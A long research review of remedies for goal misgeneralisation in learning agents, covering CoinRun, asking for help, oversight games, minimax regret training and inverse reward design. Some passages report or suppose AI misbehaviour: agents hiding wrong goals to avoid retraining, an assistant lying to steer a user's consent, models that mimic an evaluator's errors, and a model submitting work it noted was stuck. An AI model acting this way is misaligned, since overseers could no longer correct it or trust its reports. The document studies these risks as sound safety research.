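DAgger, the best-known method for learning from a supervisor's corrections, dates from 2011, before the study of goal misgeneralisation. It addresses a problem with copying demonstrations. The learner makes small errors and drifts into situations that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow. With DAgger, the learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those answers as well as the demonstrations. For the CoinRun novice, this would produce many examples of turning back for a missed coin, but also a great many "step right" answers, because DAgger doesn't select the situations that distinguish the goals.

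De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, choose their questions more carefully. In their example, a network learns to drive by copying a person, and its input includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings but fails on the road. To fix this, they train one network to act with any subset of its input features. Each subset is a candidate, and the expert answers questions about the situations in which the candidates disagree most.

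On two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the right features with few questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on the first and tens of thousands on the second to reach similar rewards. On three Atari games, however, asking the expert did not work, and de Haan and colleagues had to choose between the candidates by reward instead. They suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to reward. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies the idea to a robot's camera images and also selects by reward, so it uses no human answers.

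The method also needs features that separate the true cause from the misleading one. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar features together, the score after 20 questions worsened from −140 to −165.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network to find the candidates itself. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or by the background, and ordinary training finds only one of these rules. Lee and colleagues give one network several output layers, called heads, each of which must label the training images correctly. Training also uses unlabelled images from the new conditions, including some cows on sand, and pushes the heads' predictions on these images to be statistically independent.

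Independence works better here than plain disagreement. A head that always gave the opposite answer on the new images would disagree every time but would still be using the same feature. The training therefore minimises the mutual information between two heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where a and b are their predictions. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an animal head and a background head agree on half of the images and have I = 0. Two identical heads have I = ln 2, or about 0.69, and so do two heads that always contradict each other.

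In the second stage, the program finds the new images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. One labeled image, such as a cow in the desert, can be enough to choose the head. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default and found that one was enough in a test that paired handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles. On data in which the misleading feature matched the label perfectly, their method did better with 4 labels than two ways of retraining a network did with 128.

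In one of those datasets, the training images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. On the hardest group of test images, the method got 82.4% right. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8%, and using labels to choose between the two raised that only to 36.0%. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy feature, so choosing between them helps little. This may also be why the ensemble did poorly as an uncertainty signal in the CoinRun follow-up, since its members won't disagree at the coin if they have all learned to run to the right.

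The method did less well on a dataset of faces, where it classified 55.0% of the hardest group correctly. The best rival reached 81.1% when its designers could tune it with group labels, but 40.6% without them. The method also needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions before it can produce useful candidates. All these tests used classifiers, which make single predictions rather than acting over many steps.

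A simpler approach is to ask about whatever the network is least confident about, as the maximum probability signal does in CoinRun. This can work when the network has good features. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a version of the bird images in which 5% of the training birds had the wrong background. Networks pretrained on a large image collection picked out these mismatched birds. They needed a fifth as many labels as with random choice to reach the same accuracy, and were 11 percentage points more accurate with the same number of labels. Networks without pretraining did no better than with random questions, or did worse.

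Tamkin and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each network's second-to-last layer and found that bird and background were much easier to tell apart in the pretrained networks. This result supports the view that a learner can ask about a distinguishing feature only if it already represents that feature well. The CoinRun novices learned from game reward alone, so a novice with a pretrained visual network would be worth testing.

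### The closest existing test of repair

*CoinRun*, a 2023 paper from the company Aligned AI, comes closest to testing repair in an agent with a proxy goal. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, where it received no reward. The company's algorithm compared images from those levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the correct function by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

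Asking about the goal directly avoids the "step right" problem, because each possible answer fits only one candidate. The agent then played 50,000 new levels without help and got the coin in 71.70% of them, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. It also turned back for coins it had passed. A version that trained on the average of the two functions, without the person's answer, reached 65.42%. About half of the gain therefore came from finding the second candidate and practising on the new levels, and half from the answer.

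This result meets the main test for repair, since the agent did better alone on new levels after the help ended. It is still weak evidence for the proposal to ask when uncertain, because the question was a planned part of the procedure and wasn't triggered by an uncertainty signal. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidates, so other researchers can't check that step. Nor does the paper give a score for an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from a lack of skill.

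No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an agent with a proxy goal ask for help, train on the answers and then play alone in situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Plaut writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has studied learning from demonstrations as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and he proposes starting with existing methods in CoinRun. Such an experiment would need a second agent that trains on the same number of answers from randomly chosen steps. Without that comparison, an improvement would show that the supervisor's answers can teach the goal, but not that asking when uncertain works better than asking at random.

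## Can asking for help itself be learned wrongly?

In both CoinRun studies, a separate program decided when to bring in the supervisor, so the novice learned nothing about asking. An agent that asks on its own has to learn when to ask and what to do with the answer. Its training can fit more than one rule for doing this, just as CoinRun's training fit both going to the coin and going to the wall. Shah and colleagues describe a language model that learned the wrong rule for asking questions and a game-playing agent that learned the wrong rule for following another player.

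### A model that always asked something

The language model was Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the value of any unknown variable and gives the result once it has them all. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

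Gopher generalised correctly to problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

The results with one and three unknowns rule out the simplest wrong rule, "ask two questions". Gopher's behaviour fits "ask at least one question, then answer once nothing is missing". That rule matches the ten examples as well as the intended one does, and the two rules differ only when nothing is missing at the start. No example covered that case, although the prompt's description did.

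Needless questions do little harm here, but they make asking an unreliable sign that Gopher is uncertain. Anyone who judged Gopher by how often it asked would think it was being careful.

Newer models tend instead to ask too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The models could question a simulated human at any point. They solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about more of them, but it did not always ask when it noticed a problem. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed under alignment,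 it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, which is good evidence that it had learned more than cues specific to one kind of task.

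However, the new tasks all had gaps, just as Gopher's examples all had unknowns, so the results don't show whether the trained model would ask a needless question like Gopher's "What's 6?" when nothing is missing. The penalty doesn't discourage all needless questions, because even without the bonus, asking increases the reward on average whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap.

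Other training methods have had related problems. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes a method with no penalty for needless questions and warns that this could lead an agent to ask long or repetitive ones. That would be a flaw in the reward, whereas Gopher's examples were all correct. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) reports a failure more like Gopher's. A program learned when to call for help in tasks such as finding a toy in a set of rooms. One version learned only from situations along the best routes through its training tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it called for help often but still seldom succeeded.

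### An agent that kept following a bad guide

The other agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It is rewarded for entering the correct next sphere and penalised for entering a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received. In training, it sometimes had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order and dropped out at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone, although following was not itself rewarded.

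Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it and got a large negative score, whereas an agent moving at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1. Ideally, the agent would have started exploring as soon as it saw a penalty. The researchers found this unintended failure in a system that another group had built to study how agents learn from each other.

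Every partner in training was an expert, so following the partner always meant visiting the spheres in the right order. The parallel to requesting help is imperfect because the agent never asks for anything, but a novice that trains on a supervisor's answers could learn the wrong goal in the same way. It might learn "do what the supervisor does" instead of "get the coin", and would then collect coins only as long as the supervisor did.

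An agent that weighed the supervisor's errors against its own would stop deferring to a guide this bad. The sphere agent had never trained with a bad guide, so it had no reason to learn to track a guide's mistakes. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to follow selectively. For an agent that asks for help, this would mean including some wrong answers in training and letting the agent find out that they are wrong.

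### Would an agent with a wrong goal ask at all?

An agent that asks for help only when it suits its own goal would be more worrying than Gopher, which asked too readily, or the sphere agent, which followed too readily. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical advanced systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but knows its designers will penalise it for acting on that goal. Both behave well throughout training, so training could produce either.

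The same reasoning applies to requests for help. Suppose an agent values reaching the wall at 10 and getting the coin at 0, and it understands that a supervisor would take it to the coin. Asking is worth 0 to the agent, and acting alone is worth 10. If a request might also lead the designers to discover the goal and retrain the agent, asking is worth even less. Such an agent might ask during training, when asking earns reward, and later report high confidence and stop asking.

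In CoinRun, an observer could not tell a confident agent from one hiding its goal, because both would pass the coin without asking for help. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun novice was hiding anything.

An agent could also ask for help and then influence the answer. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life, which mostly meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call because she would rather not get sick. The assistant tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease, and she agrees to the restaurant. Someone reading a log of the conversation would see that the assistant had consulted her and that she had consented.

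Plaut raises the objection himself: "You're assuming that the agent wants to cooperate with you." He replies that requests for help are part of the training meant to align the agent, but he grants that an already misaligned agent would probably not ask. He adds that this training can continue once the agent is in use. His example of an agent that starts out uncertain about its objective comes from his theoretical work with colleagues, in which the agent begins with no learned goal and so has none to protect.

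This reply is coherent, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot. If misaligned agents stay silent, we can infer little about a deployed agent's goal from the fact that it doesn't ask for help. The agent may have the right goal, a wrong goal that it pursues with confidence, or a wrong goal that it is hiding. Garber and colleagues showed that even an agent that shares the human's goal sometimes does best by not asking, so silence is not evidence of a wrong goal either.

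The reply also does not help an agent whose goal is already settled. Both CoinRun studies used such an agent, because the researchers trained the novice on reward alone and added the requests for help afterwards. Those experiments provide evidence on whether uncertainty signals can detect a wrong goal. They do not test the version Plaut defends here, in which asking shapes the goal as the agent learns it, and support for that version is still theoretical.

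The agent would also have to stay uncertain for long enough. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that many partially learned goals already give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. Hudson proposes having the agent pursue the reward it would expect if it could block updates without penalty, so that it gains nothing by actually blocking them. Clark conjectures, without proof, that most trained systems treat their goals as settled, and he acknowledges rival views. If he is right, designers would have to create the uncertainty deliberately and find a way to check that they had succeeded. The agent's questions during training would not be enough to show this, because an agent that had only learned to act unsure would ask the same questions as one that was unsure.

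### The right answer or the supervisor's answer

An agent that is fully cooperative, asks whenever it is unsure, and learns from every reply can still learn the wrong thing from those replies. Friedl and colleagues study how to get an AI system to report honestly what it believes about matters that people cannot check. In one of their examples, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to say whether the code works or to say what the engineer would say. Both rules score perfectly in training, and they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call an agent that follows the second rule an evaluation simulator.

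They use their broader result about ambiguous training conditions to prove that correct labels cannot rule this out. If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong under some other conditions, training that selects only for performance may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training, in a pattern the agent can learn, then under the paper's assumptions every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

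Training can teach an agent to reproduce the engineer's mistakes if they follow a pattern. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code and misses the same kind of bug 20 times. An agent that reports the truth agrees with 980 of the labels, while one that predicts the engineer's labels can agree with all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the 20 mistakes were random, no agent could predict them, and reporting the truth would still be the best rule available.

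A supervisor's systematic errors also affect when an agent asks for help. For example, a CoinRun supervisor might never notice coins behind crates and always reply "step right" there. After enough of these replies, the agent can predict them with near certainty. Its uncertainty is then low where the supervisor is reliably wrong, so it has no reason to ask, and asking again would only get the same reply. Repeating a question does help when errors are random. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

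A supervisor's blind spot also undermines the test of whether the agent's goal has been repaired. If the same supervisor judges the retrained agent when it plays alone, the agent can pass while ignoring every coin behind a crate. In CoinRun, the game's own score would reveal the problem, but outside a game there may be no score that is independent of people's judgement.

Real networks do not always copy their teachers' mistakes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. They suggest that this happens when the correct rule is simpler for the strong model to learn than the teacher's misunderstandings. The theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't rule this out, because it concerns agents that fit the feedback as well as possible. But *Trust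 Functions* (2026) summarises research in which student models inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct these. The damage is much worse under distribution shift, which is also when an agent is supposed to ask for help.

Harris and colleagues tested a way to use feedback whose flaws are known. They trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each example was labelled with how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the test, the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a case the model had never seen in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine training runs failed to improve. Designers could label a supervisor's answers in a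 similar way, but only for weaknesses they already know about.

### The Oversight Game

A supervisor can be useful without knowing the right goal. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a human who may know much less about the task than the agent does. They freeze a trained policy and add a layer that decides when to ask for help. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The layer then chooses to "play" or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

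| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human cannot intervene when the agent plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. It also means the human can never correct an agent that never asks.

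Their main guarantee has two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ captures what either player gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. Each player's expected return is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy).

The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that U_human does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, meaning that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

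Suppose the agent would do better in some situation by playing instead of asking. The human's policy is the same either way, so U_agent does not change and the agent's gain must come from a rise in Φ. U_human does not fall, so the human is no worse off whenever the agent benefits from more autonomy.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, but then the guarantee is true almost by definition. An agent with a settled goal of its own may not meet the conditions. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for rewards that differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, in which the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40, which is not much protection when stepping into lava in their gridworld carries a penalty of 50.

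That gridworld, Lavaland, has 10 by 12 squares. The base policy learned, on a map without lava, to reach a goal in the far corner along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then put lava across the paths in three places, and the policy took the agent through all of it. The "human" was a program that could detect immediate danger but had no information about the agent's destination. When it intervened, it chose a random move that did not lead into lava. Requests and oversight each carried a penalty of 0.1.

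As the two players learned by trial and error on the map with lava, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached its goal. Both players began by intervening on about half of the steps and ended at 28.2%. Random moves were enough because the base policy could already steer the agent to its goal once a move had pushed it off a blocked path and onto the grass.

The researchers tested the agent on the same map where it had learned where to ask, much like the skylines in CoinRun, so Lavaland doesn't show that the agent would ask before a hazard it had never met. A second, more encouraging experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's instructions leave out something important. One language model decided whether to ask, and another played the human. After training on 114 of the scenarios, the assistant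 asked at 99.4% of risky points and only 3.9% of safe ones. The average reward on the 30 held-out scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. However, these scenarios test whether an agent notices a gap in its instructions, and an agent that has learned a wrong goal may not notice one.

The help in Lavaland could prevent accidents, but it could not fix a wrong goal. If the base policy had been heading for the wrong corner, the human's corrections would not have shown which corner was right, because the human picks safe moves at random. Even more informative corrections would not change the base policy, which is frozen. The general form of the shared reward penalises unsafe actions, requests and oversight but leaves out the destination, so it would not penalise the agent for reaching the wrong corner safely. A human who knew the intended goal could steer the agent to the right corner, but only while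 the help lasted.

Help of this kind can even make an agent better at pursuing a wrong goal. A CoinRun supervisor who knew about monsters but not coins would more often get the novice safely to the right-hand wall.

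## How does asking for help compare with other remedies?

An agent that asks for help gets human information after deployment, in the situations where it asks. Other remedies supply that information during training or use no supervisor at all. The remedies also differ in how much designers must know beforehand and in whether they change the agent's policy, which a remedy must do to count as repair.

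### Moving the coin during training

The most direct remedy is to include training situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin randomly placed in different shares of the training levels. They then counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin but still reached the end of the level. This happened far less often when just 2% of the training levels had moved coins than when none did, and larger shares reduced it further.

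The human information here is the game's ordinary reward. An agent that runs past a moved coin gets no reward, so training now favors going for the coin. This requires no labeling and no one to be available later, but someone has to think of moving the coin or build a level generator varied enough to move it by chance.

A little variety in training is not always enough. In the maze version, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear from size 1 to size 16, and the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

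The timing of variety in training may also matter. The CoinRun agents encountered moved coins from the start. Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two training stages could significantly change what their maze agents learned to value, at least when the two goal objects shared a feature. Adding moved coins after an agent has learned to run right might therefore work less well.

### Searching for the levels that matter

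Designers may have a simulator that occasionally produces distinguishing levels without knowing which ones they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that finds such levels by looking for regret. In their work, regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level θ and the return of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else.

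Ordinary training maximises the average return, so rare kinds of level hardly affect the result. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on its worst-case mix of levels. In practice, a second program, called the adversary, keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret. While the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies more levels with the cheese away from the corner. Once the mouse goes for the cheese, those levels no longer have unusually high regret.

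Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. The theorem about ordinary training extends the earlier argument that it can stop at the proxy policy if the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, the margin by which training falls short of the optimum. If a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, and a policy pursuing the proxy can lose more than C on each, then training can produce a policy that loses more than β × C on average in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

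The theorem about minimax regret training guarantees that a policy within ε of the optimum for that objective has a regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment is no greater, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix.

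The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce. It also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose the cheese is behind either a left or a right door, the mouse can't tell which, and it gets only one try. On an even mix of the two levels, no policy can get its average regret below 0.5, so a mouse that picks a door at random satisfies the minimax objective. If the cheese is always behind the left door in deployment, that mouse still has an average regret of 0.5, although always picking the left door would be better.

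Regret is also a better target for the adversary than a low score. Some randomly generated mazes wall off the cheese, so every policy scores zero. An adversary that looks for low scores could keep choosing these mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. An adversary that looks for high regret would have no reason to choose them, because their regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on mazes chosen for low scores can leave an agent with the wrong goal.

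### Three gridworlds with a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three 13-by-13 gridworlds. The table shows roughly what share of training levels had to be distinguishing ones for ordinary training to produce the intended goal.

| Gridworld | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
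| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the keys and chests environment, opening a chest uses up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys wasted time on ones it couldn't use.

The researchers tried two adversaries. One stored high-regret levels that had come up in training and replayed them. The other, called ACCEL, also made small changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall. Both relied on an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return. A practical estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. An idealised one calculated the true maximum with an algorithm written for each gridworld, but designers could rarely write such an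 algorithm for a realistic task.

With the cheese in the corner, every version of minimax regret training produced the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the idealised estimate did well in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, including the smallest, one in 100,000.

The weaker versions still failed in some cases. The replaying adversary can only repeat levels that have already come up, so it had few distinguishing levels to repeat when they were very rare. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to reach by chance when there are few chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was probably too low. For example, if an agent has never opened more than one of three chests on a level, the practical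 estimate uses one chest as the maximum and gives a regret of zero.

When there were no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. In that case, the designers supplied the missing information by writing an editing rule that let the cheese move.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels are available before deployment and that the reward on them is correct, but not that designers know the proxy goal or can recognise these levels in advance. Where no distinguishing levels are available, they suggest that other assumptions may be needed and point to Trinh and colleagues' work on asking for help. The two approaches are therefore complementary, because minimax regret training deals with rare situations that a simulator can produce and asking for help is meant for those it can't.

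### Planning for several possible rewards

The assumption that the reward is correct can also fail. If the designer never thought of a situation, the reward they wrote may reward the wrong behavior there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

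They consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as how many squares of grass or dirt a path crosses. Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w the true ones. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(b × w·f).

Here f is the average feature count of the paths an agent would take in training if it followed v, w·f is the true value of those paths, and b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights:

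P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(b × w·f) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. If the training map contains no lava, the lava count in f is zero for every reward, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z. The agent learns about grass and dirt from the written reward but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

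The agent then needs a way to act on this uncertainty, because maximising the average reward would ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample possible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward. For example, suppose each lava square is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the short route crosses two of them, and a detour loses 0.5. An agent that maximises average reward takes the short route because the lava averages to zero, while the cautious agent takes the detour because the short route could lose 2. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

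Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for reward. If one option's reward is set to zero by convention, the agent treats that reward as certain and chooses the option unless the alternative is better under every sampled weight. In an initial comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they measured reward relative to the typical features of the training environment.

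They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland, like the one Overman and Bayati used later. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. An agent that took the written reward literally often went through the lava, while the cautious agent largely avoided it. In a harder version, the agent had no "lava" feature and received 50 raw numbers for each square. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. Both agents did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label squares only as grass, dirt or target, because it was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target.

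The drawback of caution is that the agent would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper, assumes only that the agent has a prior over the true rewards and can approximately update it, but the same requirement applies to that prior. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what the designer wants.

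Inverse reward design was built for flawed rewards, but its approach could also apply to CoinRun, where the reward was correct. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall explain the training rewards equally well, so an agent could consider both goals and plan cautiously. If it could get back from the wall, it might go there first and then return for the coin, satisfying both goals. This doesn't work in the dish gridworld, where the attempt ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. Every plan scores zero under at least one of the two goals, so in the worst case no plan is better than standing still. The agent would need more information to choose between the goals, and one answer from a supervisor could provide it.

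### One question about two goals

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the algorithm in Aligned AI's paper *CoinRun*, asks for that answer. Like *Diversify and Disambiguate*, it finds several explanations of the training data and then chooses one.

ACE found its two candidates, the coin and the right-hand end, by comparing two sets of data. The first contained rewarded and unrewarded situations from ordinary levels, each represented by two successive images and a code for the action taken. The second recorded the agent's first 50 steps in each level with a moved coin, when it was mostly moving right. A person then chose between the candidates by picking one of two pictures, which provided a single bit of information, and further training with the chosen function changed the policy.

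Besides collecting more coins, the retrained agent changed its behavior in other ways that fit the new goal. In one level, the standard agent stayed on the left because monsters blocked its way. The retrained agent jumped straight to the coin, because the monsters no longer mattered once it had the reward.

ACE uses human attention much more efficiently than a novice that asks about individual moves, because the answer to its one question always separates the two goals. But designers must have access to the new kind of level before they can ask it, and one of the two candidates must be the intended goal. A novice that asks during deployment doesn't need either, but it does need a signal that triggers the request at a useful moment.

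### A language model as the judge

A language model can take over some of the human's work. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the mouse in the maze. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps, gave the model 300 records of the mouse's behaviour, and asked it how the goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of the queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

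They then followed its suggestion and put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places. They formed 1,800 pairs from 158 recorded attempts, and GPT-4 judged which attempt in each pair was better. It tended to pick whichever attempt was shown second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these judgments to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, and then finished training the mouse on the original mazes with this model's scores as its reward.

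Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. On fully random mazes, the mouse did better than a mouse trained throughout on the game's reward for seven of the sizes, and about equally well for the other three. The paper describes one agent of each kind for each size, so chance could explain some of the differences.

There was no improvement when the cheese was always in the same corner, as one would expect, because the final training took place in the original mazes. The feedback came from situations that distinguish the cheese from the corner, so the reward model may have learned that cheese matters more. But training with that model can't teach the agent the difference in mazes where every path to the corner is also a path to the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory chose this arrangement to cover cases where designers can't change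 the training environment or don't have the true reward in a new one. The same reward model might do more if training could continue in the new mazes.

The judge did not need to be good at solving mazes. When the researchers showed GPT-4 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, it judged 77% correctly. It solved only 10% of the 50 mazes they gave it, all of them needing three moves or fewer. This is encouraging for supervision by models, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better judge would not help in the fixed-corner case, where the training mazes are the problem.

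### Watching every step

A supervisor could also check every action, whether or not the agent is uncertain enough to ask for help. These checks can catch the agent even when it is completely confident about jumping over the coin.

Plaut considers having a person check every step too slow, and impractical once many systems are in use. If each agent acts every ten seconds and a check takes five, one person can supervise two agents. If the agents ask for help on only 2% of steps, the same person can supervise 100. However, this is possible only because nobody checks the other 98% of steps, and those will include the mistakes an agent makes confidently.

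Another AI system could check the agent's actions, but Plaut points out that it may misgeneralise too. The problem would be worst if the two systems had similar training. If a novice and its supervisor had both learned to run to the wall, the supervisor would approve every move the novice made towards it.

Constant supervision can correct an agent's actions indefinitely without repairing its goal. It could help repair the goal if designers trained the agent on the supervisor's moves. The supervisor would then show the agent what to do in every situation it reached that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, though most of the moves would still be uninformative, such as "step right".

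### Doing nothing when nobody can help

Sometimes an agent has no supervisor to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that must decide when to hold back without one. At each step it can commit by following the policy it learned in training, or abstain by using a safe fallback with a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it commits.

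Each situation is a point in space, and its distance from the origin measures how much it differs from the training conditions. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate L as the distance grows. The agent therefore knows that the policy works in familiar situations, but has to find out how far from training it still works.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant situations are common enough. But caution cannot always keep regret low. If every situation in a run of T steps is at distance T, committing might earn 1 each time or lose about L × T at once. The agent can find out which only by risking a loss comparable to everything it could earn in the run, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly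 than T.

Their algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of roughly ln T, where T is the number of steps in the run. It divides the space within that distance into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. For a run of a million steps with one number describing each situation, the distance is about 13.8 and the cells are 0.01 wide, so the algorithm has about 2,800 cells to learn about.

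If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero as runs get longer, but this can take a very long time. If each situation is described by one number and all constants are set to 1, the main part of the bound grows as T^(2/3) × (ln T)², where T is the number of steps. This is larger than T until a run reaches about 25 million steps, so for shorter runs the bound doesn't guarantee an average regret below 1 per step. The bound is weaker when each situation is described by more numbers, though the algorithm may do better than the bound in practice.

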